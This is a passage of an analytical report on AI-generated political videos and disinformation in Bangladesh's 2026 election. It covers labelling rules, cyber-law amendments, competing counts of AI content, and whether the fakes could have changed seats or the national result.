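Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, told Abrar and Islam that the existing law was not clear enough and that AI content should have to carry a disclaimer. He thought the Commission should already have ordered this and still had time to do so for the rest of the campaign. The EU observers' account of the rules for social media mentions no such order.

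A disclosure rule has advantages over the bans in the Code. An official can see whether a video has a notice without judging whether its contents are true, biased or harmful, which leaves less room for political favouritism. The rule would also address Chowdhury's concern about money, because a notice costs nothing and a poor candidate could keep using AI.

India already has such a rule. Before the Bihar state election, its election authorities required parties to put a prominent notice on AI material, and they repeated the requirement in April 2026. News On AIR's *Election Commission urges responsible use of social media during ongoing elections* (2026) reports that the notice must also name whoever produced the content. Platforms must act on misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of learning of it.

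However, India's labelling duty applies to parties, candidates and their campaign representatives. If Bangladesh copied it unchanged into its Code, it would not cover Uttarbanga Television, because nobody has linked the page to a party. Clause 16(g) probably doesn't cover the page for the same reason. A Bangladeshi rule would be of little use unless it covered everyone who posts realistic AI video about the election.

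The three-hour limit does cover unofficial pages, because it applies to the platform. It is also the riskiest part of the Indian model. Three hours is very little time to decide whether a video in Bengali is misleading, and a company that fears penalties may delete a genuine recording of a politician. Labelling is the better part to copy, although a label would not have excused the false accusation in the one-armed woman's video.

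### What observers recommended

Both international missions thought the platforms should do more, but they differed on how to achieve this. One of the EU Election Observation Mission's six priority recommendations was that Bangladesh amend the cyber ordinance to put binding duties on social media companies. These could include special measures around elections, openness about how their algorithms work and regular reports on moderation. The observers thought sending takedown requests after a fake had spread was a weak way to manage the problem.

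The Commonwealth Observer Group mostly encouraged the companies to act voluntarily, for example by publishing information about their Bengali-language moderators and by expanding Meta's fact-checking programme. It gave more practical advice to the Election Commission, which it wanted to run its monitoring unit all year, maintain a public list of verified campaign accounts, and publish short updates on how it handles violations of the Code, including those it sends to social media companies. Such updates would have made it possible to check the 29 per cent figure.

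The group also suggested aligning parts of the Code with the platforms' own rules. This would help with the problem Shish Haider Chowdhury described, because Facebook is more likely to grant requests based on its own rules, but it would not help with content that Facebook permits.

### The cyber law since the election

The interim government's ordinances needed the new parliament's approval to remain in force. On 10 April parliament unanimously passed a Cyber Security Bill that replaced the 2025 ordinance, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened*. Some English-language sources call it the Cyber Protection Act. The fate of Article 73A, which was also introduced by ordinance, is less clear.

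On 8 June Home Minister Salahuddin Ahmed told parliament that Bangladesh had no legal power to make Meta remove content by a deadline and that he wanted the law to set a 24-hour limit. bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh plans cyber law overhaul to force Meta to remove harmful content* (2026) quotes him on how the companies respond to requests: "They say your legal framework is not strong enough." He had begun drafting the change that morning.

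Ahmed, a BNP leader, had himself been the target of a forged Jamuna TV card that showed him inviting the Awami League into an alliance. But the content he complained about in parliament targeted the prime minister, the prime minister's wife and daughter, and other political leaders. A deadline for removing fakes would protect any victim of a deepfake, but ministers who are the subject of posts could also use it to shield themselves from criticism.

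Parliament passed a first amendment to the new Act on 30 June (BSS, *Cyber Security Amendment Bill, 2026 passed in JS*, 2026). Two days later, a cabinet committee was working on another (BSS, *Committee formed to review, finalise draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act, 2026*, 2026).

The version of the draft that Prothom Alo described would punish spreading "rumours" or "disinformation" online with up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to four million taka, or both. The longest prison term under the campaign code is six months. Several policymakers told the newspaper the draft was meant to curb AI-made video, audio and images.

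The draft defines disinformation as false, distorted or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive or harm. The one-armed woman's video would very likely qualify. A "rumour", however, is any unverified claim that causes or might cause confusion, panic or unrest, even if it is true and the person spreading it means no harm. A reporter who correctly revealed that officials were hiding a disease outbreak could be guilty if the officials refused to confirm it.

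Ahmed said in September that the law would protect women and young people from cyberbullying and include safeguards for journalists, according to The Bangladesh Today's *Cyber law to protect journalists, curb cyberbullying, restore decency online* (2026). The next day the Committee to Protect Journalists called on the government to withdraw or substantially revise the draft, in *Bangladeshi journalists face 10-year jail terms for ‘unverified’ reporting* (2026). The committee objected that the draft would also let the authorities block journalists' work and deregister news outlets. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury had already told Prothom Alo that officials were certain to abuse such a law. Human rights groups compared the draft to the Digital Security Act in a joint statement, Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*.

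In late November the amendment was still a draft. Amnesty International objected that officials could remove material merely "likely to" undermine security or create religious hatred, according to IANS's *Rights body raises alarm over potential misuse of Bangladesh's proposed cyber law* (2026). The objection is strong, because almost any heated post about religion could meet that test. Some limit on such posts is still necessary, because the "Protect Our Sisters" groups called for retaliation against Hindu men. But a law could prohibit direct calls for violence without giving officials so much discretion.

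On 8 July Information Minister Zahir Uddin Swapon told parliament that the government had also launched two projects against AI misuse and deepfakes, because existing staff could not cope with digital threats. BSS's *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026) gives no names, budgets or timetables. Swapon also mentioned agreements with China on sharing AI expertise. The projects could fill the gap that the EU observers found if they give election officials detection tools and people trained to trace accounts, but Swapon's remarks do not indicate whether they will.

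### Preparing for local elections

Local elections will be the next large test of the rules. In July the Election Commission drafted a code for union parishads, the councils that govern groups of villages. The Daily Observer's *EC prohibits microphones, AI-generated campaign in UP polls* (2026) describes tighter rules on AI content, although its headline suggests a complete ban.

The Commission published final codes for all five types of local council on 6 September. Prothom Alo's *Posters banned again in local elections, social media campaigning permitted* reports that candidates may campaign online but may not use AI to spread misinformation, fake news or hate speech, or to attack someone's character. As in the national election, they must first register their accounts with the returning officer. Violators face prison or a fine, and the Commission can cancel a candidacy in serious cases.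 The article mentions no requirement to label AI content.

Registering candidates' accounts would not have revealed who ran Uttarbanga Television and will not reveal who runs similar pages in future elections. Fakes may also be harder to catch in local contests. A video with a few hundred views could matter in a union parishad election, but a fact-checker in Dhaka is unlikely to notice it.

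## How much there was and whether it changed votes

Nobody has a full count of the AI-made political content that Bangladeshis saw before the vote. Several organisations counted part of it, but they counted different things, and their totals range from about 60 to 86,000. The largest figure probably comes from a misunderstanding.

### The main counts

From 14 December 2025 to 14 January 2026, the reporters Bubun and Ayon monitored 615 Facebook pages, profiles and public groups that they thought might spread disinformation, hate speech or similar material. They found 97 items that they recognised as AI-made, which together drew 1.6 million reactions, comments and shares in their first 24 hours. Only 19 of the 615 accounts, about 3 per cent, had posted them.

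The reporters judged each item by eye, then ran it through DeepFake-o-meter. The tool gave 91 items a probability of 88 to 99 per cent of being AI-made and four items 73 to 79 per cent. One image scored 31 per cent, but the reporters still judged it synthetic. That leaves one of the 97 items unaccounted for. The high scores make false alarms unlikely, but the tool tested only items the reporters had already picked out, so it could not measure how many convincing fakes they had missed.

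Pro-Jamaat accounts posted 50 of the items, pro-BNP accounts 30 and pro-Awami League accounts 17. Four pro-Jamaat pages drew 78 per cent of all engagement and the pro-Awami League accounts drew less than one per cent, which leaves at most about a fifth for the pro-BNP accounts. Nearly all the pro-BNP engagement went to one page, Next Insight Network.

Bubun and Ayon classed only 38 of the 97 items as disinformation. They called another 50 manipulative, meaning that the items stirred up fear or bias, or presented a false choice, without verifiable evidence. The number of AI items rose from nine in the first week to 33 in the last, but these numbers are small enough that a few busy pages could have produced most of the increase.

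The EU Election Observation Mission identified 173 AI-generated videos. More than half promoted Jamaat and a fifth promoted BNP. The observers followed some 900 Facebook pages and close to 300 TikTok accounts, but they do not explain how they decided that a video was AI-generated. The main text of their final report lists 23 million views and 478,000 shares for the videos, while an annex lists 27.8 million views and nearly 490,000 shares. The larger figures may come from a later count of the same videos, but that would mean views grew by about 21 per cent while shares grew by less than 3 per cent.

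Fact-checkers count false claims instead of posts. *2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso, 2026) covers 1,185 political claims debunked by nine fact-checking organisations. Of these, 528 directly concerned the election, and about 63 of those involved AI. Nearly seven in ten of the AI cases were videos.

The largest figure comes from the trade news site Digi Bangla Tech. *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls* (2026) reports that the Election Commission had identified 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation by 2 February. The Commission used eMonitor+, a monitoring tool from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

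| Source | Period | Unit | Sample | How AI was identified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubun and Ayon | 14 December to 14 January | Posts | 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups | By eye, then with DeepFake-o-meter | 97 AI items, 1.6 million engagement in 24 hours |
| EU Election Observation Mission | The campaign, exact dates not given | Videos | Probably the Facebook and TikTok accounts it followed | Not explained | 173 AI videos, 23 million or 27.8 million views |
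| Raso | 11 December to 20 February | Separate false claims | Fact-checks by nine organisations | Each organisation's own checks | 528 election claims, about 63 involving AI |
| Digi Bangla Tech | 11 December to 2 February | Posts | Facebook and X | Not explained | 86,000 items, probably not all AI-made |

### The 86,000 items

The 86,000 items were probably posts that AI had analysed rather than made. UNDP's *United Nations Support to the 13th National Parliamentary Electoral Cycle of Bangladesh* (2026) gives a similar number for posts that AI and human monitors had "processed and analyzed" with eMonitor+. That total was more than 93,430 by 3 February, one day after the period in the news report ended. UNDP does not describe these posts as AI-made, or even as false.

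If both published numbers were right, about 92 per cent of what the tool processed would have been AI-generated misinformation. That is very hard to believe, because the tool also looks for hate speech and gender-based violence, and people mostly write such posts themselves. According to Digi Bangla Tech, 36,000 of the 86,000 items were violent or hateful, which fits ordinary Facebook posts better than AI videos.

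The way the tool works could explain the mistake. UNDP's *Monitoring Digital Media during Nepal's 2026 Elections* (2026) describes eMonitor+ as using AI to collect and analyse posts, after which people can verify a smaller sample. An official or a reporter could easily have mistaken "detected by AI" for "generated by AI". This is an inference, since UNDP has not published how many of the Bangladeshi posts were AI-made.

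A larger study makes the figure look even less likely. Build Up's *Understanding Harmful Digital Narratives and Behaviours ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026) classified about 499,000 posts from Facebook, TikTok and X over seven months and identified 35,600 as misinformation or disinformation of any kind. For its figure to be right, the Election Commission would have had to find more than twice as many in under eight weeks, all of them made with AI.

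### Why the counts cannot be added

The counts overlap, so adding them together would count some items more than once. The video of the one-armed woman, for example, could appear as several posts in a study of Facebook pages, as one video in the EU observers' collection and as one claim among the fact-checks. Prothom Alo's *1,185 political disinformation cases in 72 days; 45pc linked to polls* repeats Raso's totals, so it does not confirm them independently.

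Engagement and views cannot be added together either, and the teams measured them over different periods. Bubun and Ayon counted engagement for one day after each post, while the EU observers do not specify when they stopped counting views.

The smaller totals are all far from complete. Abrar and Islam's label audit alone found 807 AI uploads in the first half of January, several times as many as either Bubun and Ayon or the observers found.

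The share of misinformation that used AI also depends on where researchers looked. It was about 12 per cent of the election claims in Raso's analysis and about 26 per cent of the items that Dawn reported on. Raso's figure is probably too low as a share of what people saw, because collections of fact-checks tend to miss invented voters. Each claim also counts once, however many people saw it.

### About one view for every five voters

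Bangladesh had 127.7 million registered voters, according to UNDP. The EU observers' higher total of 27.8 million views works out to roughly one view for every five voters, as does the lower total of 23 million.

About half of all voters were active on social media, so the average among them would be around 0.4 views. The views were spread very unevenly. Some people watched several clips, or the same clip several times, and some viewers were abroad or too young to vote, so most voters probably saw none of these 173 videos.

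But many people must have seen AI videos that the observers did not count. The fruit seller's video on Uttarbanga Television had passed eight million views by mid-January, more than a quarter of the observers' higher total, and it is unclear whether they included it. The real average for all AI political videos was certainly above 0.2, but it is not known by how much.

The same observers also recorded 23 viral bursts of divisive content, whether or not it was made with AI. Together, the bursts drew about 23 million views in their first 24 hours. By the lower total, the 173 AI videos drew about as many views, but over a longer period. Some of the bursts may have involved AI videos.

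### The party with the larger online audience lost

The EU Election Observation Mission found that Jamaat and the NCP together received 129 million views online, against 13 million for BNP. Pro-Jamaat material made up most of the AI content and received most of the engagement with it.

BNP then won easily.

| Party | Seats | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|
| BNP | 208 | 50.2% |
| Jamaat | 68 | 31.6% |
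| NCP | 6 | 3.0% |

BNP and its allies had 211 seats, and Jamaat and its allies had 77. BNP supporters had mocked Jamaat during the campaign as an "internet bubble party", and the result seemed to prove them right.

It does show that online views are a poor predictor of a Bangladeshi election, but the videos may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how Jamaat would have done without them. The result would look the same if they had raised its share of the vote from 30 to 32 per cent, changed nothing, or cost it a point among voters who disliked the fakes.

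The two parties differed in many other ways. Leading newspapers gave Jamaat about two-thirds as much coverage as BNP. BNP representatives appeared 17 times on Jamuna TV's main political talk show during the monitoring period, and Jamaat's appeared seven times. BNP's supporters spent about €332,500 on advertising on Meta's platforms, compared with about €225,200 by Jamaat's.

Jamaat's online lead may partly reflect its support among young people. Its student wing had won all five of the student union elections held from mid-2025 onwards, and students are more likely than elderly villagers to share political videos. The party could therefore have dominated Facebook without persuading anyone new.

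### How much the videos could have changed

The size of BNP's win rules out some large effects. BNP received about 37.1 million votes and Jamaat about 23.3 million, a difference of 13.8 million. About 6.9 million people would have had to switch from one party to the other to close that gap.

The pro-BNP AI videos that the EU observers found had too few views to explain BNP's lead over Jamaat. They made up a fifth of the videos in the observers' collection and drew less engagement than the pro-Jamaat ones. A fifth of 27.8 million views is about 5.6 million. Even if each of those views had come from a different Jamaat supporter who then switched to BNP, the switches would not have accounted for the lead. Videos outside the collection could raise the number of views, but no plausible campaign persuades everyone who watches.

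Most of the videos supported Jamaat, so they are more likely to have helped it. If so, BNP would have won by more without them and would still have formed the government.

Some individual seats, however, were close. The average winner led by about 20 percentage points, but the margin was under five points in roughly a fifth of constituencies, including nine where it was under one point. Raso reports that the margin was under 5,000 votes in 22 seats. Jamaat and its allies won 11 of these, and BNP and its allies won nine.

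In a seat with a margin of 4,000 votes, the result would have changed if just over 2,000 of the winner's voters had switched to the runner-up. If the 27.8 million views had been spread evenly over Bangladesh's 300 constituencies, each would have had about 93,000. If 2 per cent of those views had each persuaded a different local voter to switch, that would have been almost enough. This would be a large effect for clips lasting a few seconds, but it is possible. AI videos could therefore have decided a few seats, and nobody would be able to tell which ones.

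Even a much larger effect would probably not have changed who governed. About 60 constituencies had margins under five points. Even if BNP's side had won all of these and disinformation had reversed every result, it would still have had about 151 of the 300 seats, a bare majority. Jamaat's side actually won some of the close races, so BNP's side had fewer of them to lose.

Fakes about a particular candidate were more likely to change a local result than clips of invented voters. On election day, AI videos falsely showed at least two independent candidates, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur in Narayanganj-2 and Samiran Dewan in Khagrachhari, withdrawing and asking people to vote for a rival. In the video of Angur, he appeared to ask for votes for the sheaf of paddy, the BNP's symbol.

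Supporters who believed from such a video that their candidate had dropped out could vote differently even if their political opinions stayed the same. Those who saw it on the way to the polling centre had little time to check it. Raso does not report how many people watched either video, so their effect is unknown.

### What evidence of persuasion would require

None of the organisations that counted AI videos compared people who saw them with similar people who did not. Without that comparison, it is hard to infer a video's effect from its popularity. Many Jamaat supporters probably watched and shared the fruit seller's attack on BNP, but most of them would have voted for Jamaat anyway.

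An experiment could help separate the effect of the invented speaker from the effect of the accusation. Researchers could randomly assign voters to see the fruit seller's clip, the same accusation as plain text, or something unrelated. If the first group moved further towards Jamaat than the second, the invented speaker would have added to the accusation's effect. Asking the voters again after two weeks would show whether the change lasted.

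Such an experiment would still differ from real life, because participants watch the clip they are given, while people on Facebook scroll past most clips and see some that contradict one another. People can also tell a researcher one thing and do another in the voting booth. A result from another country would apply even less directly, especially if that country's voters have weaker party loyalties or more experience of AI video.

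Research in neighbouring India and in Taiwan gives some indication of how AI propaganda might work, but not of how effective it is. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke mainly to people who track and counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed people who make political content, including influencers and consultants.

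Most of these people had expected deepfakes meant to deceive voters and damage candidates, but they saw few. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people and often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Many of the videos praised a candidate instead of attacking one.

The people who made clips of invented voters in Bangladesh also produced plenty of flattering material, but they usually hid their use of AI. This may be because they were anonymous and had little reason to fear punishment, whereas a consultant with paying clients has a reputation to protect. The Indian findings are therefore a poor guide to how Bangladeshi viewers would have understood the clips.

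The interviews in Taiwan are more relevant because people there saw deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common a political view seems. Bangladesh's invented voters could have had the same effect, even on a viewer who doubted each one.

If so, an experiment with a single clip could miss most of the effect. Researchers would need to show people many clips over several weeks and ask both whom they expected to win and how they planned to vote. Daepp and colleagues measured neither. Their interviews are good evidence of what people in the field had seen and believed, but weak evidence of what voters did.

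### The case that AI shaped the election

Some writers are nevertheless confident that AI had a large effect. Global Voices calls this Bangladesh's "first AI-saturated election" and concludes that AI "overhauled the political battlefield". Its evidence is the review of 72 fact-checked cases, about one a day in a period when fact-checkers were debunking an average of 16 political claims a day. It also says the volume of AI fakes overwhelmed the fact-checkers. They were probably overwhelmed, but mostly by material other than AI fakes.

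The evidence better supports Global Voices' description of an escalation towards election day. Raso counted 150 political claims involving AI, including those not directly about the election. There were roughly two or three a day during the official campaign and 11 in the last 48 hours before voting, or more than five a day.

Other falsehoods rose just as fast. Fact-checkers recorded 95 false claims about the election alone in the final two days, the highest concentration of the whole period. Many were rumours or recaptioned old footage about cancelled voting, seized ballot papers or attacks on polling stations. With only hours left, people had little reason to spend time making new videos, and AI's share of political claims stayed at about a tenth.

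In its headline about the Activate Rights study, the Assam Tribune claimed that AI misinformation had influenced the election. The study seems to claim instead that "coordinated narrative manipulation" was a "structural feature" of the election. Its examples include edited speeches and a boycott campaign that, according to the study, turned into attempts to stop people from reaching polling booths. Those attempts could have changed turnout without any AI, and manipulation can be a regular part of an election without deciding the result.

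The EU observers also called social media the "decisive communication channel" for swaying 55.6 million young voters. They monitored more than half a million posts, which supports their description of what was online, but they did not publish a survey of how young people voted or why. Their claim covers all social media, and AI videos were a small part of what they monitored.

Headlines sometimes overstated the research behind them. The Daily Star's *AI dominates pre-election campaigns in Bangladesh* reported on Toma's 70 clips from June 2025. Toma had collected only AI videos, so her sample could not show whether AI dominated the campaigns.

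### The case that AI was a small part of a larger problem

Raso found that AI-generated content did not dominate the false claims in its analysis. Graphic cards that imitated news outlets made up 54.5 per cent of the claims, and videos of all kinds made up 30.3 per cent.

Build Up is sceptical about the influence of online politics in general. It found that parties, their media cells and well-known commentators produced a disproportionate share of the discussion, which therefore did not reflect what ordinary people thought. The largest theme it found was calls for calm, tolerance or unity, with 18,300 posts. Despite months of hostile posts, the election was largely peaceful.

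This is a good reason not to treat Facebook as an opinion poll, but it is weaker evidence that nobody was persuaded. Build Up's published findings are based on posts, and a peaceful election day does not show why people voted as they did. Build Up warns that long exposure to misleading content can still wear down trust in institutions.

The sceptics have the better case that AI did not change the national result, because the margin was so large and most of the AI material favoured the losing side. They also have the better case that AI accounted for a small share of the false claims that fact-checkers caught. But AI had a larger role in one kind of propaganda, cheap partisan videos with invented witnesses, which people could not have produced in such numbers without it.

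### Doubt about real evidence

Fakes can also do harm without changing a vote, through the "liar's dividend" that the Oversight Board warned about, in which people dismiss true information as fake. Build Up found 13,600 posts that used accusations of "fake news" or propaganda to discredit opposing views, more than a third as many as it classed as misinformation or disinformation. The accusations made it harder for readers to tell which claims someone had checked.

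Build Up does not report how many of these posts mentioned AI or how many concerned genuine recordings. Politicians called unwelcome reports fake long before AI could generate videos, so AI cannot be the only cause of these accusations. It may have made them more believable, but testing that would require a separate study.

A fake document also reached the High Court during the campaign. Someone petitioned the court to cancel the candidacy of NCP leader Nahid Islam, alleging that he had become a citizen of Dominica. The passport copy attached to the petition came from social media, and fact-checkers had already shown that it was false. Several news outlets reported the petition. If it had succeeded, it would have removed a major candidate from the ballot, whatever voters thought of the document. Raso does not say whether AI was used to make the passport.

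### Claims of a stolen election

False claims about the count began before there was a result. Forged photocards on election day showed invented exit polls with Jamaat well ahead. One card gave Jamaat 61 per cent and BNP 33 per cent in Thakurgaon-1. A Jamaat supporter who believed several of these cards would have expected the party to win, and would have had more reason to suspect fraud when it lost. The invented police officers who promised Jamaat 190 or 200 seats could have had the same effect.

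After the vote, posts claimed that Jamaat had lost 53 seats by fewer than 5,000 votes each, all through rigging, and had really won 135. Dismislab checked the margins and found only 22 seats that close. BNP and its allies won nine of them. If Jamaat's side had won those nine instead, it would have had 86 seats, and BNP's side would still have had 202.

The EU Election Observation Mission found two networks spreading claims of fraud. One was a group of about 30 pages centred on a single influencer, with more than three million followers in total. It had urged people to vote for Jamaat, then alleged fraud and called for protests in Dhaka once counting began. No significant protests followed. The other network, about 90 pages linked to the Awami League, claimed that polling stations had been empty and that people had cast ballots before the polls opened.

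The observers do not describe AI as a major part of either campaign. Many of the false reports of fraud that fact-checkers examined used old material, such as a video of ballot stamping from the 2024 election. Another video, said to show soldiers catching a man with a stolen ballot box in Rajshahi, was an old recording of a security drill.

The Election Commission made such claims harder to disprove. On 13 February it published the winners' names without vote counts, and it did not put full results on its website until 1 March. Before then, anyone checking the claim about 53 seats had to piece together the margins from local announcements and news reports.

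The count also had real faults. At 29 of the 78 counts that EU observers attended, staff opened the ballot boxes without first establishing how many people had voted. The observers rated ten of those counts as bad. They did not conclude that anyone had stolen the election, and they rated voting as good or very good in 97 per cent of the polling centres they visited.

Jamaat asked for recounts in 32 constituencies, and officials refused because they had already declared the results. Four of its candidates had gone to court by early March. These complaints were specific enough for a judge to examine, unlike the claim that a "deep state" had taken dozens of seats. Every party that took part, including Jamaat, accepted the overall outcome.

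In a June response to the Commonwealth's observers, the Awami League (2026) called the election "structurally compromised" and complained of irregularities, intimidation and abnormal turnout. Its main argument was that the authorities had removed it from the contest before anyone could vote. The ban was real, and whether an election without the party could be legitimate is a political question that fact-checking cannot settle. The question would remain even if there had been no AI videos.
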